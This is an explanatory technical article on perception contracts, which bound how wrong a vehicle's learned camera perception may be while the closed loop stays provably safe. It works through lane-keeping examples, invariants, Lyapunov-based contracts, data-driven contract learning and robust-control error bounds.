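# Perception contracts: from error bounds on learned perception to closed-loop safety

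## What a perception contract is and what it must show

A perception contract is a limit on how wrong an autonomous vehicle's perception may be while the vehicle stays safe. It applies when a neural network (a program that learns its task from labelled examples) turns camera images into measurements, and a conventional controller uses those measurements to steer or brake. Computer scientists at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign developed the idea in 2022 and 2023, first for cars and farm robots and then for aircraft. They did so because engineers have decades-old methods for proving that a controller behaves well when its inputs are roughly right, but hardly any for proving that a large network's outputs are roughly right. A contract lets engineers work on the controller and the network separately, provided that they can combine the two results at the end.

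### A car that steers by camera

The usual example is a car that keeps itself in its lane with one camera. *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the formulas for such a system. A network called LaneNet picks out the pixels that belong to lane markings in the camera image. Conventional software then fits curves to those pixels and computes the car's distance from the lane centre and its heading error, which is the angle between its heading and the lane. A percept is a low-dimensional quantity, like this pair of values, that perception estimates for the controller. The controller computes the steering angle by adding the heading error to a correction that grows with the distance from the centre, up to the steering limit. The car then moves, and the camera captures the road from a new position.

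In the closed loop, perception informs control, control moves the vehicle, and the movement changes the next image. This makes a lane keeper harder to judge than a program that labels photographs. If the network places the car too far to the left in one image, the controller steers right, and the next image shows the road from a position the car would not have reached with a correct estimate.

The car's distance from the lane centre must never exceed half the lane's width. That requirement is easy to write, but nobody can write the matching one for the network, because it would have to specify which images show a car 40 centimetres left of centre. One difficulty is the number of possible images, which is 256 to the power of 1.8 million for a colour picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels, according to Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep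 Learning Components*. A worse difficulty is that the same position produces different images at noon, at dusk, on wet asphalt or with worn paint, and no formula connects them. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, consider it impossible to formally characterise the set of images that a camera can capture in a given situation.

### Specifying the error instead of the image

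A perception contract is a set of allowed pairs of true and estimated percepts, taken at the same moment, under which the closed loop is provably safe. It doesn't describe the image or how the perception system processes it. Any sensible contract for the lane keeper would allow a car that is 40 centimetres left of centre to be estimated as 45 centimetres left. It would not allow a car at the left edge to be estimated as right of centre, because the controller would then steer it out of its lane.

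An article in Nautilus about the Illinois work compares this to driving with an inaccurate speedometer. A driver who knows that the speedometer is never off by more than 5 miles per hour can avoid speeding by keeping the needle 5 below the limit, without knowing why the reading is wrong or how wrong it is at the moment. The conclusion follows by arithmetic from the 5 mph bound, but it also depends on someone having checked that the bound holds in all conditions, including on cold mornings and with new tyres.

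A perception contract can allow different errors in different states, whereas the speedometer's margin is the same at every speed. Suppose a car must stay within 80 centimetres of the lane centre. After each image it moves back by a fifth of the offset it estimates, and wind can push it another 10 centimetres off course before the next image. At the 80-centimetre edge, the car must move back at least 10 centimetres to offset the wind, so its estimate must be at least 50 centimetres, and perception can understate the offset by at most 30. At the lane centre, an error of 3.5 metres would move the car only 70 centimetres, so it would stay within the limit even with the wind. Astorga and colleagues describe the same pattern for their lane-tracking vehicle, which tolerates larger errors when it is centred and aligned with the road than when it is near the edge or at an angle.

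### Correctness and conformance

A contract creates two obligations, correctness and conformance. Correctness means that the closed loop is safe for every perception output the contract allows. Conformance means that the real perception component's outputs stay within the contract. Astorga and colleagues proved that if both hold, the real vehicle is safe.

Each is easy to get without the other. A contract that allowed the lane keeper errors of up to one metre would be simple to satisfy, but it would prove nothing, because a car at the edge of its range could estimate that it was on the opposite side of the centre and steer outwards. A contract of one centimetre would easily prove safety, since the car in the example tolerates errors of 30 centimetres, but in rain the camera-based estimates would violate it within seconds. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023)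 note that enlarging a contract can achieve any desired degree of conformance, at the risk of losing the safety proof. A useful contract must allow the errors the network actually makes, but only errors the controller can tolerate. If no such contract exists, engineers can improve the network or the controller, or narrow the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions, such as road type, light and weather, in which the system is meant to work. Li and colleagues narrowed the domain for an automated landing system, keeping only the combinations of ambient light and sun angle for which they could find a contract that held.

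The two obligations also call for different kinds of evidence. Correctness concerns the controller and the physics of the car, which engineers can describe with equations, so established proof tools can handle it. Conformance depends on the network, the camera and the weather, and is harder to establish. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* that existing tools for proving properties of neural networks cannot establish conformance directly. Those tools relate a network's output to its input pixels, whereas a contract relates the output to a true position that is not part of the input. Some groups close the gap with a mathematical model of the camera and the scene, but their proofs then hold only for the modelled scene. Astorga and colleagues conclude that conformance to the real world cannot be formally proved,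 and propose extensive testing with images from the field and synthetic images of rare events.

Sayan Mitra, a co-author of most of the Illinois papers, and his team have proved correctness for lane tracking in cars, which Nautilus describes as a proof of safety. In the same article, however, Mitra describes the guarantee for conformance as statistical.

The vehicle also can't check the contract directly as it drives, because that would require the true percept, and a car that knew its true position would not need the network. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) instead infer from each estimate the set of true states that could have produced it, and their controller acts on the most dangerous of them. (*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) similarly maps each estimate to its possible error.) They tested the method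 in simulation on 45 car-following scenarios that had ended in a safety violation, and it kept the car safe in 33. They attribute the other 12 to failures of conformance, because they had learned the sets of possible states from data and the sets did not always contain the true state. The method therefore still requires showing that they do.

### Where the idea came from

This pattern of argument comes from software and is about forty years old. Programs that run at the same time and share memory can overwrite each other's data. To deal with this, *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs* (Jones, 1983) added two clauses to each program's specification: a rely-condition, which lists what the developer may assume about outside interference, and a guarantee-condition, which limits the interference the program may cause. If the conditions match, developers can build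 the programs separately. Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning. *Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) made the word "contract" familiar, using the example of a Paris courier. The client hands over a package of at most 5 kilograms and pays 100 francs, and the courier delivers it within four hours. If the package is heavier, the courier does not have to deliver it. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Damm and colleagues, 2018) later gave a mathematical theory of contracts for engineered systems in general.

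In the same year Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu proposed contracts for vehicles with neural perception. In their emergency-braking example, the rest of the car guarantees a stop within three seconds if the network classifies a traffic light as red, so the network needs a guarantee of its own. To provide one, they grouped training examples into clusters and used a proof tool to show that the network gives the same label to every input within a certain distance of a cluster's centre. They tested this on a collision-avoidance system for drones, whose networks take five numbers as input rather than camera images. They proved 177 such regions safe, though for 52 of them they ruled out only particular wrong labels. Mitra and colleagues' survey, which Păsăreanu co-wrote, notes that a contract based on what one can prove about the network will hold but may not be enough to make the vehicle safe.

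In 2022, Hsieh and colleagues started instead from the requirement that the car stay in its lane. They worked back through the controller's code to find the perception outputs that would violate this requirement, and kept the largest set of outputs that would not. They then measured how often the real network's outputs fell within this set on simulated images. In some parts of the car's range of positions, they did so more than 90 per cent of the time. Hsieh and colleagues called the result an "approximate abstraction of perception". Astorga and colleagues introduced the name "perception contract" in their 2023 paper.

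In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) developed a similar approach in parallel. They computed the weakest assumption about a network's outputs that is enough to keep an aircraft on its taxiway, meaning the one that rules out nothing unnecessarily. They consider it infeasible to prove formally that the network and camera satisfy this assumption, and use it mainly to guide testing and to monitor the network's outputs. Later work continues both approaches. In *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) extended perception contracts from keeping a vehicle within bounds to making it converge on its intended path. In the second line of work, *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Păsăreanu, 2025) describes a method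 that bounds the probability of failure as conditions change along the route.

### One image and a whole drive

A proof of correctness usually relies on an invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves once it is inside. In the example, the offsets up to 80 centimetres form an invariant as long as no estimate is more than 30 centimetres off. To prove this, one shows that a car starting anywhere in the set is still in it after one step, even with the worst allowed error and the worst wind. Repeating the step covers a drive of any length. Because the proof assumes the worst error in every frame, it holds whether errors are scattered or come in runs, and the whole drive is safe if perception conforms to the contract in every frame. The main alternative is to compute a reachable set for each moment, which contains every state the system can be in at that time.

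The evidence for conformance comes in smaller pieces. A per-frame certificate is a mathematical proof about a network's output for one image, or for a defined set of images around it, such as all those that differ from it by a slight change in each pixel. It typically bounds how much the output can change when the image changes, but not the nominal error, which is the difference between the network's output on the unperturbed image and the truth. It also doesn't cover the images the camera produces a second later. Conformal prediction, for instance, provides statistical evidence by turning errors on calibration data into a bound that holds for a new case with a chosen probability. If the case is a single frame, the probability applies only to that frame.

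A filter or tracker often sits between the network and the controller. A filter combines successive measurements with a motion model to estimate the current state. It can smooth away an isolated mistake, but it can also carry a mistake into later frames where the network is right. A tracker is a filter for detected objects that also assigns detections to objects and determines when to drop an object. If the network fails to detect the car ahead for half a second, the tracker determines whether the controller still brakes for it. A per-frame certificate applies only to the network's output, not to the filter or tracker output that the controller acts on.

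The central question about perception contracts is how certificates for single images can support a safety claim about thousands of consecutive ones, and it is not obvious that any number of them can. At 20 frames per second, an hour's drive has 72,000 frames, so a network that conforms in 99.9 per cent of them breaks its contract 72 times. Scattered breaches last a twentieth of a second each, but 72 in a row would leave the car driving for 3.6 seconds on estimates that its safety proof does not cover. How the breaches are distributed depends on error correlation, meaning that an error in one frame makes errors in other frames more or less likely. Suppose the network in the example sticks at "centred" while the wind pushes the car 10 centimetres further out per frame. With a uniform error limit of 30 centimetres, the first breach comes at an offset of 40. A single breach there would leave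 the car at 50, still inside its invariant, whereas five in a row would take it to 90.

Hsieh and colleagues were optimistic that, because a camera's view changes smoothly, an analysis of the whole system over time might tolerate occasional misclassifications that a proof about one image has to count as failures. Smooth change can also make errors persist, since whatever misleads the network in one frame, such as a patch of fog or a repainted line, is probably still in view in the next. The assumptions of Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues are somewhat unusual in that they concern sequences of outputs. Many of the methods that Mitra and colleagues surveyed model perception as stateless, mapping one observation to one estimate, and they leave perception over time to future work.

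## Contracts derived from invariants and Lyapunov functions

To derive a perception contract, engineers start by assuming that perception is perfect. They give the controller the car's true offset and heading and prove that the car then stays in its lane, usually by finding an invariant. Astorga and colleagues take this proof as given and work out how far an estimate can be from the truth before the proof fails. In most states the estimate can be somewhat wrong, because several steering commands would keep the car in its lane, and many estimates lead to one of those commands.

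### The definition and the main theorem

Astorga and colleagues treat a drive as a sequence of steps. In each step, the environment, which includes the road and the car's mechanics, moves to a new state with a new true percept. The controller then reads a percept and issues a command. A configuration describes the whole system at one moment: the true percept, the latest command, any memory the controller has, and latent variables, such as the wetness of the road, that affect the motion but that the controller doesn't receive. The invariant is a set of configurations that includes every starting configuration and no unsafe one. The system never leaves this set while the controller reads true percepts.

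Now suppose the controller reads an estimate instead of the true percept. The estimate preserves the invariant at a configuration if the resulting command leads to another configuration inside the invariant. A perception contract is a condition on pairs of true and estimated percepts. Whenever a pair meets the condition, the estimate must preserve the invariant at every configuration in the invariant that has that true percept.

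The word "every" makes this demanding, because the same true percept can occur at different speeds or on different road surfaces. In one of the paper's examples, a car was in the rightmost of three lanes and pointed towards the middle one. LaneNet recognised only two lanes, so the controller placed the car in the left one and held its heading instead of steering right. After this step, the car would still have satisfied the invariant at low speed but not at a higher speed. The contract therefore rules out the estimate at all speeds, whereas a slow test alone would not have revealed the problem.

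The main theorem states that the real vehicle is safe under two conditions. The first is that the environment model engineers used in the proof includes every behavior of the real environment, with the same true percepts. The second, conformance, is that the contract allows the pair formed by the true percept and the network's estimate in every configuration the real vehicle can reach.

The proof uses induction on the number of steps to show that the real state always has a counterpart in the model that has the same true percept and lies inside the invariant. This holds at the start because the invariant contains every starting configuration. Suppose it holds after n steps. The vehicle has reached this state, so by conformance the contract allows the estimate. By the definition of a contract, the resulting command keeps the model inside the invariant. When the real environment moves, the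 model allows the same move, and the new configuration is again inside the invariant. The claim therefore holds after n + 1 steps, and so for a drive of any length. Since the invariant contains no unsafe configuration, the drive is safe.

Each step of the induction requires the estimate to satisfy the contract at the vehicle's actual state. If one estimate violates the contract, the induction fails at that step. The vehicle may still be inside its invariant, and the induction could then restart from the new state, but the theorem provides no way to check whether the vehicle is still inside.

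The theorem also appears circular, because conformance has to hold in the states the vehicle can reach, but those states depend on the estimates. Li and colleagues answer in their 2023 work on landing that a very crude overestimate of the reachable states is enough to begin with. One can then use the contract to prove a much tighter requirement. Miao and colleagues avoid the issue with a more compact definition that requires conformance throughout the invariant. Their contract M assigns to each state x the set M(x) of allowed estimates.

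### How much error a simple lane keeper tolerates

A lane keeper with one percept is simple enough to solve by hand. Let y be the car's offset from the lane centre in metres, positive to the left, and let perception report y + e, where e is the error. After each image the controller moves the car back by a fraction k of the reported offset, and wind moves it by d. The next offset is

y' = y − k(y + e) + d.

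With k = 0.5, suppose the wind moves the car at most 0.1 m in either direction and the invariant is that y stays within 0.5 m of the centre. With perfect perception, a car at the edge moves back to 0.25 m, and the wind can push it out to 0.35 m at worst, which leaves a margin of 0.15 m. The controller halves the perception error, so an error of 0.3 m can move the car by 0.15 m, which is exactly this margin.

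A bound that is the same everywhere must therefore be at most 0.3 m. In general, if the invariant extends r metres to each side and the wind reaches D, the limit is r − D/k when k is at most 1. The car in the earlier example corrected only a fifth of its offset but had 0.8 m of room, which gives the same 0.3 m. With 0.5 m of room, that gentler controller could not tolerate any error.

The bound is also tight. If perception understates the offset by 0.3 m in every frame while the wind keeps blowing to the left, the car's offset approaches 0.5 m but never exceeds it. If the error is 0.4 m instead, the car moves from the centre to 0.3 m, then 0.45 m, then 0.525 m, so it passes 0.5 m in three frames.

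A bound that depends on the state allows much more error. The formula for the next offset simplifies to y' = 0.5(y − e) + d, so the next offset stays within 0.5 m for every allowed wind exactly when y − e is between −0.8 and 0.8. The error can therefore be anything from y − 0.8 to y + 0.8.

| True offset y | Errors the car tolerates | Estimates the car tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 m | −1.3 to 0.3 m | −1.8 to −0.2 m |
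| 0 m | −0.8 to 0.8 m | −0.8 to 0.8 m |
| 0.25 m | −0.55 to 1.05 m | −0.3 to 1.3 m |
| 0.5 m | −0.3 to 1.3 m | 0.2 to 1.8 m |

At the centre of the lane, the car tolerates errors of up to 0.8 m either way in its estimated offset. At the left edge, it tolerates errors from −0.3 m to 1.3 m. Understating the offset there is dangerous because the controller corrects too little, but overstating it sends the car across the centre to the other side of the lane, where it still has room. Keeping only the errors that are harmless at both edges gives the 0.3 m bound.

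The estimates the car tolerates are centred on 2y, twice the true offset, because the controller corrects only half of the estimated offset. An estimate of 2y would therefore bring the car exactly back to the centre. A contract measures an error by its effect on the car, which can differ a lot from the size of the error.

In the drive with the 0.4 m error, the state-dependent contract allows that error at offsets of 0 and 0.3 m. At 0.45 m it allows only 0.35 m of understatement, so only the third estimate violates it, whereas all three violate the uniform bound.

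The table describes the largest possible contract for this car. The weakest assumption that Păsăreanu and colleagues compute for their taxiing aircraft is also a largest set of this kind. They derive it from a model in which perception can be wrong at any time. Astorga and colleagues doubt that engineers can use such a set for every vehicle, because with realistic steering it can be too complicated to describe with any reasonably simple formula. They and the other Illinois authors therefore look for simpler sets and use data about the real network to choose them.

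### Fitting a ball around the network's average error

Hsieh and colleagues used a simulated electric car driving at 2.8 metres per second in a lane four metres wide. They defined the tracking error as √(d² + ψ²), where d is here the offset in metres and ψ is the heading error in radians. Their invariant required that this error never grow from one step to the next.

They first divided the car's states, with offsets up to 1.2 m and headings up to 15 degrees, into a grid of 40 to 160 cells. In each cell they generated images with known true percepts, ran the perception software on them, and fitted a linear formula that predicts the software's average output from the true percept. The formula captures bias, so if LaneNet tends to place the car 10 centimetres too far left in some part of the lane, the formula predicts that error.

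The contract for a cell is a ball centred on this predicted output, so the data determine its position. To find how large the ball could safely be, Hsieh and colleagues used the optimisation solver Gurobi to search all the states in the cell for the estimate closest to the predicted output that would make the controller break the invariant. They subtracted the solver's margin of error from the distance to that estimate and set the radius just below the result. If the solver proves that no such estimate exists, the radius is infinite.

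As a final check, they replaced perception in the controller's C code with a function that can return any value in the ball, and verified the result with CBMC, a tool that checks C programs against stated conditions. Checking the code matters because it can differ from the formulas. For example, the formula for the steering angle divides by the car's speed, so the code has to use a different arctangent function to avoid dividing by zero. Computing the contracts took about four and a half minutes for the coarsest grid and 18 minutes for the finest.

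The method is fast because a ball is a simple shape, but balls exclude many harmless errors. In the example above, the car at the left edge tolerates errors from −0.3 m to 1.3 m. If the network is right on average, the largest ball has a radius of 0.3 m, so the contract rules out harmless overestimates between 0.3 m and 1.3 m. Each cell also has a single radius, which must be safe for the worst state in the cell. With one cell from the centre to the left edge, the radius is 0.3 m throughout. Splitting the cell at 0.25 m raises the radius in the inner half to 0.55 m. Hsieh and colleagues also found that finer grids gave contracts that fitted the real network better.

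Astorga and colleagues later measured what share of the safe estimates the balls included for the lane keeper. In the parts of the lane where all of the network's training estimates were safe, the balls included 95 per cent of them on average. In the other parts, they included only 51 per cent of the safe estimates, and none in the worst region.

### Learning a contract from counterexamples

Astorga and colleagues aimed to include all the safe estimates in their data. They replaced the balls with decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no tests. Each test compares a sum or difference of true and estimated percepts with a threshold, so a tree can describe irregular shapes. They used the same vehicle model with 20 steps per second, and let the speed vary between 2.5 and 3 metres per second in some experiments.

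The data were 24,144 simulated images from roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn. For each image, Gurobi determined whether the network's estimate would preserve the invariant in every configuration with the same true percept as the image. Estimates that would preserve it became positive examples, and the rest negative.

Two programs, a learner and a teacher, then alternate. The learner builds a tree that accepts all the positive examples and rejects all the negative ones. The tree might still accept dangerous pairs that never occurred in the data, so the teacher, which again uses Gurobi, searches everything the tree accepts for a pair that would break the invariant. If it finds one, it adds the pair to the negative examples, and the learner builds a new tree. The loop ends when the teacher finds no more counterexamples. The finished contract accepts every safe estimate in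 the data and should accept no dangerous one, even one that no image has produced.

This last guarantee has a gap. Gurobi approximates trigonometric functions and rounds numbers, so it sometimes returns false counterexamples. Astorga and colleagues checked the counterexamples with Z3, another solver. When Gurobi could produce only false ones, they accepted the contract but acknowledged that they had not technically proved it safe in such cases.

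They ran the loop in each of 40 regions of the lane. With variable speed and the more flexible of two sets of tests, it found a contract in every region. This took about 5 minutes on average in regions where the network's training estimates were all safe and 15 minutes elsewhere. One region took 141 rounds. At constant speed, with the same tests, the loop found no contract in seven regions. For a farm robot that steers between rows of crops, it found a contract in all 25 regions.

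One of the contracts covers a car that is 0.6 to 1.2 m left of the centre and points slightly back towards it. The tree adds the offset error in metres to the heading error in radians, counting each as positive when it weakens the steering back to the centre. If the sum is below 0.163, the tree accepts the estimate as long as the heading error is below 0.132 radians, or about 7.6 degrees. If the sum is between 0.163 and 0.415, the estimate has to pass a further test that depends on the car's true position and heading. If the sum is 0.415 or more, the tree rejects the estimate.

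The tree has no limit in the other direction, so perception can overstate the offset by any amount. This is the same asymmetry as in the hand-worked example. The car travels only about 14 centimetres between images, so even at full steering it cannot cross the centre before the next estimate arrives. Once it moves into another region, another contract applies. Astorga and colleagues think people could hardly write such a contract by hand, although they can read it.

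### Proving convergence and narrowing the environment

An invariant allows a vehicle to stay at the edge of the invariant set indefinitely, but an aircraft on its landing approach has to converge on its planned path. Engineers prove convergence with a Lyapunov function V, which assigns a non-negative number to each state and decreases along every possible motion until the system reaches a target region. In their 2025 paper, Li and colleagues define a Lyapunov perception contract by requiring V to decrease for every estimate the contract allows. If M(x) is the set of estimates allowed in state x, the rate of change of V must be at most −W(x) for every estimate in M(x), where W is zero inside the target region and positive outside it. If the real perception conforms to such a contract, the aircraft converges on the target region.

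For the lane keeper, let V be the car's distance from the centre, and suppose that no perception error exceeds E. The next distance is then at most half the current one plus E/2 plus 0.1 m, so the distance shrinks whenever it is more than E + 0.2 m. With errors of up to 0.3 m, the car converges to within 0.5 m of the centre, which is the invariant from before. With errors of up to 0.1 m it converges to within 0.3 m, and with perfect perception to within 0.2 m. More accurate perception therefore guarantees that the car converges closer to the centre, rather than only adding margin to the same guarantee.

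Li and colleagues also reverse the order of construction. Hsieh and colleagues let the safety proof set the size of the contract and then measured whether the network fitted into it. Li and colleagues take the size from the network's errors and then test whether the proof succeeds. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. It samples aircraft positions and environmental conditions, runs the perception software on the images, and fits a formula for the average estimate in each state.
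2. It fits a second formula for a radius around that average, large enough to include a chosen share of the sampled estimates.
3. It divides the states into a fine grid and computes an upper bound on the rate of change of the Lyapunov function in each cell, for all estimates within the radius. If the bound is negative in every cell outside the target region, the contract is correct and the algorithm stops.
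4. Otherwise it removes some of the environmental conditions, moving closer to a nominal condition such as normal light with no glare, and starts again with the rest.

Removing bad conditions removes large errors, so the contract shrinks and the proof becomes easier. If the aircraft is stable under the nominal condition, Li and colleagues can show that the algorithm eventually succeeds. The algorithm returns a contract and the set of conditions under which the contract is meant to hold. That set is a candidate for the operational design domain.

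They applied the algorithm to a simulated landing that starts 2.3 km from touchdown, with a target region in which the aircraft is within 3.6 m of its planned path. The conditions were the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun. They also used Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports with varying light and snow. In both cases the algorithm found a contract and a set of conditions for it.

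The resulting conditions can be hard to guess. In the 2023 version, which used reachable sets instead of a Lyapunov function, Li and colleagues found that the algorithm removed many conditions with dim or very bright light. It also removed a patch of conditions with almost normal brightness, because sun glare hid the runway markings, and kept some dim conditions in which the sun made up for the weak ambient light. Eight of ten simulated landings under the removed conditions violated the safety requirement. For a wider range of starting positions, the algorithm flagged combinations of position and lighting as unsafe, and all 30 simulated landings from those combinations failed.

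The radius covers only a chosen share of the sampled errors, so the result does not establish the full conformance that the safety theorem requires. The range of conditions that remains may also be too narrow to be useful. For a racing drone, the 2023 algorithm took 23 rounds and ended with a small region around clear air and bright light.

### Invariants that leave no room for error

Whether a contract exists can depend on the choice of invariant. For example, Astorga and colleagues first used an invariant for their lane keeper that required the car to move closer to the centre at every step. A controller with perfect perception can do this. But if the car is a centimetre to the right of the centre, even an excellent network may estimate that it is a centimetre to the left. The controller then steers right, which moves the car away from the centre and violates the invariant.

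The car that corrects half its offset shows this effect. If there is no wind and the only requirement is that the car never end up further from the centre than it was, the error for a car at offset y to the left of the centre must be between −y and 3y. Perception can then understate the offset by up to half a metre when the car is half a metre from the centre, but by only one centimetre when it is one centimetre away. At the centre no error is allowed, so no uniform bound above zero can satisfy the requirement.

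Hsieh and colleagues ran into the same problem. In the cells around the lane centre, the balls they computed were tiny or did not exist, because the network's average output alone broke the invariant. They compare this to a known limit in control theory, that a controller with coarse measurements cannot bring a system to rest exactly at a chosen point. The car was in no danger in these cells, since it was in the middle of its lane and pointed straight ahead.

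A weaker invariant solves this problem. Astorga and colleagues required the next tracking error to be at most the larger of the current error and a threshold ρ, which they set to 1, so the error could grow only up to ρ. The car starts with a tracking error of at most 1.23, so it stays within 1.23 m of the centre, inside the lane boundary at 2 m. With this change, the number of regions in which all the training estimates were safe rose from 22 to 30 out of 40. Hsieh and colleagues instead required only that the tracking error stay below 1.27, and the gap around the centre disappeared.

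In both studies, the weaker invariant did not help where the car was far from the centre and pointed outwards. Those failures are real, since the training data of Astorga and colleagues include images on which the controller would steer the car off the road. The gap at the centre came from the proof alone, so a failed search for a contract does not show that a vehicle is unsafe.

### Dependence on the model and on a fixed list of percepts

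Engineers calculate the tolerable errors from a model of the vehicle's motion, and the results can be sensitive to that model. In the hand-worked example, the uniform bound is 0.5 − D/0.5. If gusts reach 0.2 m instead of 0.1 m, the bound falls from 0.3 m to 0.1 m, and at 0.25 m it is zero. The theorem requires a model that includes everything the real environment can do. Astorga and colleagues suggest that a model could include skidding up to some limit, but the one they used for their lane keeper covers only a straight road and a narrow range of speeds, with no skidding, so a proof from it doesn't apply to a car on ice, however good the car's perception is.

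Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* that nobody had studied invariant or Lyapunov contracts in visual environments whose images come from a different distribution than the one used to build the contracts.

Open traffic poses a more basic problem, because these contracts need a fixed list of percepts. The lane keeper has two, and the landing aircraft in the 2025 paper has three position coordinates. The cruise controller of Miao and colleagues adds the distance to the vehicle ahead, if there is one. On a city street, the number of relevant cars, cyclists and pedestrians changes from second to second. If the network misses a cyclist, there is no estimated position to compare with the true one, and so no position error for a contract to bound.

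Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, deal with this by treating missed detections separately from measurement noise. In their model, measurements are noisy and the perception system switches at random between modes, such as one with a measurement available and one without. They use one Lyapunov function per mode to derive a condition that depends on the switching rates. If the condition holds, the average squared tracking error stays bounded. This bound applies to the average over many drives, whereas a perception contract is meant to protect every drive. Engineers also need to know the switching rates to check the condition.

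Even if perception detected every object, the number of cases would be a problem. Hsieh and colleagues note that their grid grows exponentially with the number of percepts. Ten nearby cars, each with two coordinates for position and two for velocity, make 40 percepts. With eight intervals for each, the grid would have about 10³⁶ cells. They also tried dividing by the size of the tracking error, so that the number of levels doesn't depend on the number of percepts, but they tried this only on the lane keeper. It is also unclear what the invariant would be, since whether a car stays safe in traffic depends partly on what other drivers do.

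These contracts also do not account for past errors, so an error that is acceptable in a state is acceptable every time the vehicle is in that state. Such a contract cannot allow three missed frames in a row but not four, unless engineers add a count of missed frames to the state. Filters cause a related difficulty because their estimates depend on earlier measurements. The racing drone in the 2023 study used a filter, but Li and colleagues modelled its estimate as a function of the drone's current state and the visibility. They collected samples along the planned route to resemble those from a real flight, but a drone that reached the same position by another route could have a different estimate. Astorga and colleagues leave contracts for sequences of frames to future work.

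## Error bounds derived from robust control

Engineers derive the contracts above from an existing controller. They can also start with a bound on perception error and design a controller that stays safe for any error within it. This is the usual approach in robust control, the branch of control engineering that designs for the worst case within stated limits. For an ordinary sensor, the error bound can come from the manufacturer's data sheet. A camera with a neural network has no such data sheet, so the bound must come from another source, and the design is only as reliable as that source.

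### Keeping the vehicle near its training data

Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, treat the camera and the network together as one noisy sensor. It returns a linear function of the vehicle's state, such as its position, plus an error. Known linear equations describe the vehicle's motion. The error is small at the positions where engineers took the training images, and it grows at a limited rate with distance from them. If R is the largest error on the training images and S is the rate of growth, then

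error ≤ R + S × distance.

This holds only within some radius r of the training positions, so it is useful only if the vehicle stays there. Whether it does depends on the controller, which acts on the very estimates whose error is in question. A second inequality describes this other half of the loop. Let N be the furthest the vehicle would stray from the training positions with perfect measurements, for example because of wind or a slightly different route. Let G be the controller's sensitivity, meaning the furthest that errors of up to one metre can push the vehicle. Then

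distance ≤ N + G × error.

Each inequality needs the other. The error is small if the vehicle stays close, and the vehicle stays close if the error is small. Substituting one into the other gives

distance ≤ (N + G × R) / (1 − G × S),

provided that G × S is less than 1. If the result is no larger than r, the vehicle never leaves the region where the error bound holds. The error over the whole drive is then at most (R + S × N) / (1 − G × S). (The theorem as printed omits the S in front of N, but the inequalities in its proof give this version.)

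The lane keeper from the hand-worked example shows why the argument isn't circular. That car corrects half its estimated offset, and the wind moves it by up to 0.1 m per frame. Suppose all the training images come from the lane centre, where the error is at most 0.05 m, and the error grows by 0.5 m per metre of offset. The wind alone can hold the car 0.2 m from the centre, so N is 0.2 m. A constant error of 0.1 m eventually shifts the car by 0.1 m, so G is 1. The formulas give a largest offset of 0.5 m and a largest error of 0.3 m, the same invariant and uniform bound as before.

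One can check this frame by frame. If the car is within 0.5 m of the centre, the perception error is at most 0.3 m, so by the earlier calculation the car stays within 0.5 m until the next image, when the error bound applies again. An error only affects later positions, so each step relies on a bound that the previous step established. The car must start inside the region.

A network that always outputs "centred" shows why G × S must be less than 1. Its error is zero at the centre but grows by one metre per metre of offset, so S is 1. The car never steers, and the wind eventually carries it out of its lane. Control engineers call this requirement a small-gain condition. Dean and colleagues show that it cannot be relaxed in general, although small-gain conditions are often stricter than necessary. For a class of systems, if the condition fails, they can construct an error that grows no faster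 than S and still prevents the vehicle from settling at its target.

They therefore impose the condition as a constraint when they compute the controller. The controller may use all past measurements, so it can include a linear filter. A controller that reacts less to its measurements generally has a lower G but follows its route less closely. The vehicle's physics also limits how low G can go. For the lane keeper, G is 1 no matter what fraction of the offset the controller corrects.

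The experiments tested the method on synthetic images of a moving white circle and on dashboard images from CARLA, a driving simulator. In CARLA, position was estimated either by a network trained on about 30,000 images or by matching each image against about 200 reference images. Standard controllers, designed without the small-gain condition, drove the vehicle away from the training positions until perception failed, while the robust controllers kept it close to those positions. Both kinds of controller used the same perception software, so the choice of controller determined whether perception failed.

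The bound comes from data and a smoothness assumption. Dean and colleagues compute R from the training images. To estimate S, they take more images around each training position, find the steepest growth in error, and add a margin for positions between the samples. That margin depends on another smoothness constant, which they assume. The number of extra images doesn't depend on the number of pixels, but it grows exponentially with the number of state coordinates. With ten grid steps per coordinate, two coordinates need 100 images around each training position and four need 10,000.

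The proof also assumes that the vehicle's state determines the image. Dean and colleagues note that the results extend to disturbances with a limited effect on the network's output, such as random pixel noise. Wet asphalt or a low sun can have a much larger effect, and an error curve measured on a dry afternoon does not bound that effect, even if the curve is smooth.

### Barrier functions with a margin for error

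Linear equations describe the motion of many vehicles only roughly. A control barrier function h can enforce an invariant on vehicles with nonlinear motion. It is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The controller may let h fall, but only at a rate that shrinks to zero at the boundary, so the vehicle can approach the boundary but not cross it.

Let a(x) be the rate at which h changes in state x if the controller does nothing, and let b(x) describe the effect of a command u. The controller must choose a command for which

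a(x) + b(x)·u ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is an increasing function that is zero at zero. In practice, a program called a safety filter takes the command from an ordinary controller and replaces it with the nearest one that satisfies the inequality.

Suppose a car must stay at least 5 metres from a stationary obstacle and the controller sets its speed directly. Then h is the distance minus 5. If α(h) is 0.5h, the inequality limits the speed to half of h, which is 10 metres per second at a distance of 25 metres. But the filter needs the true distance to compute this limit.

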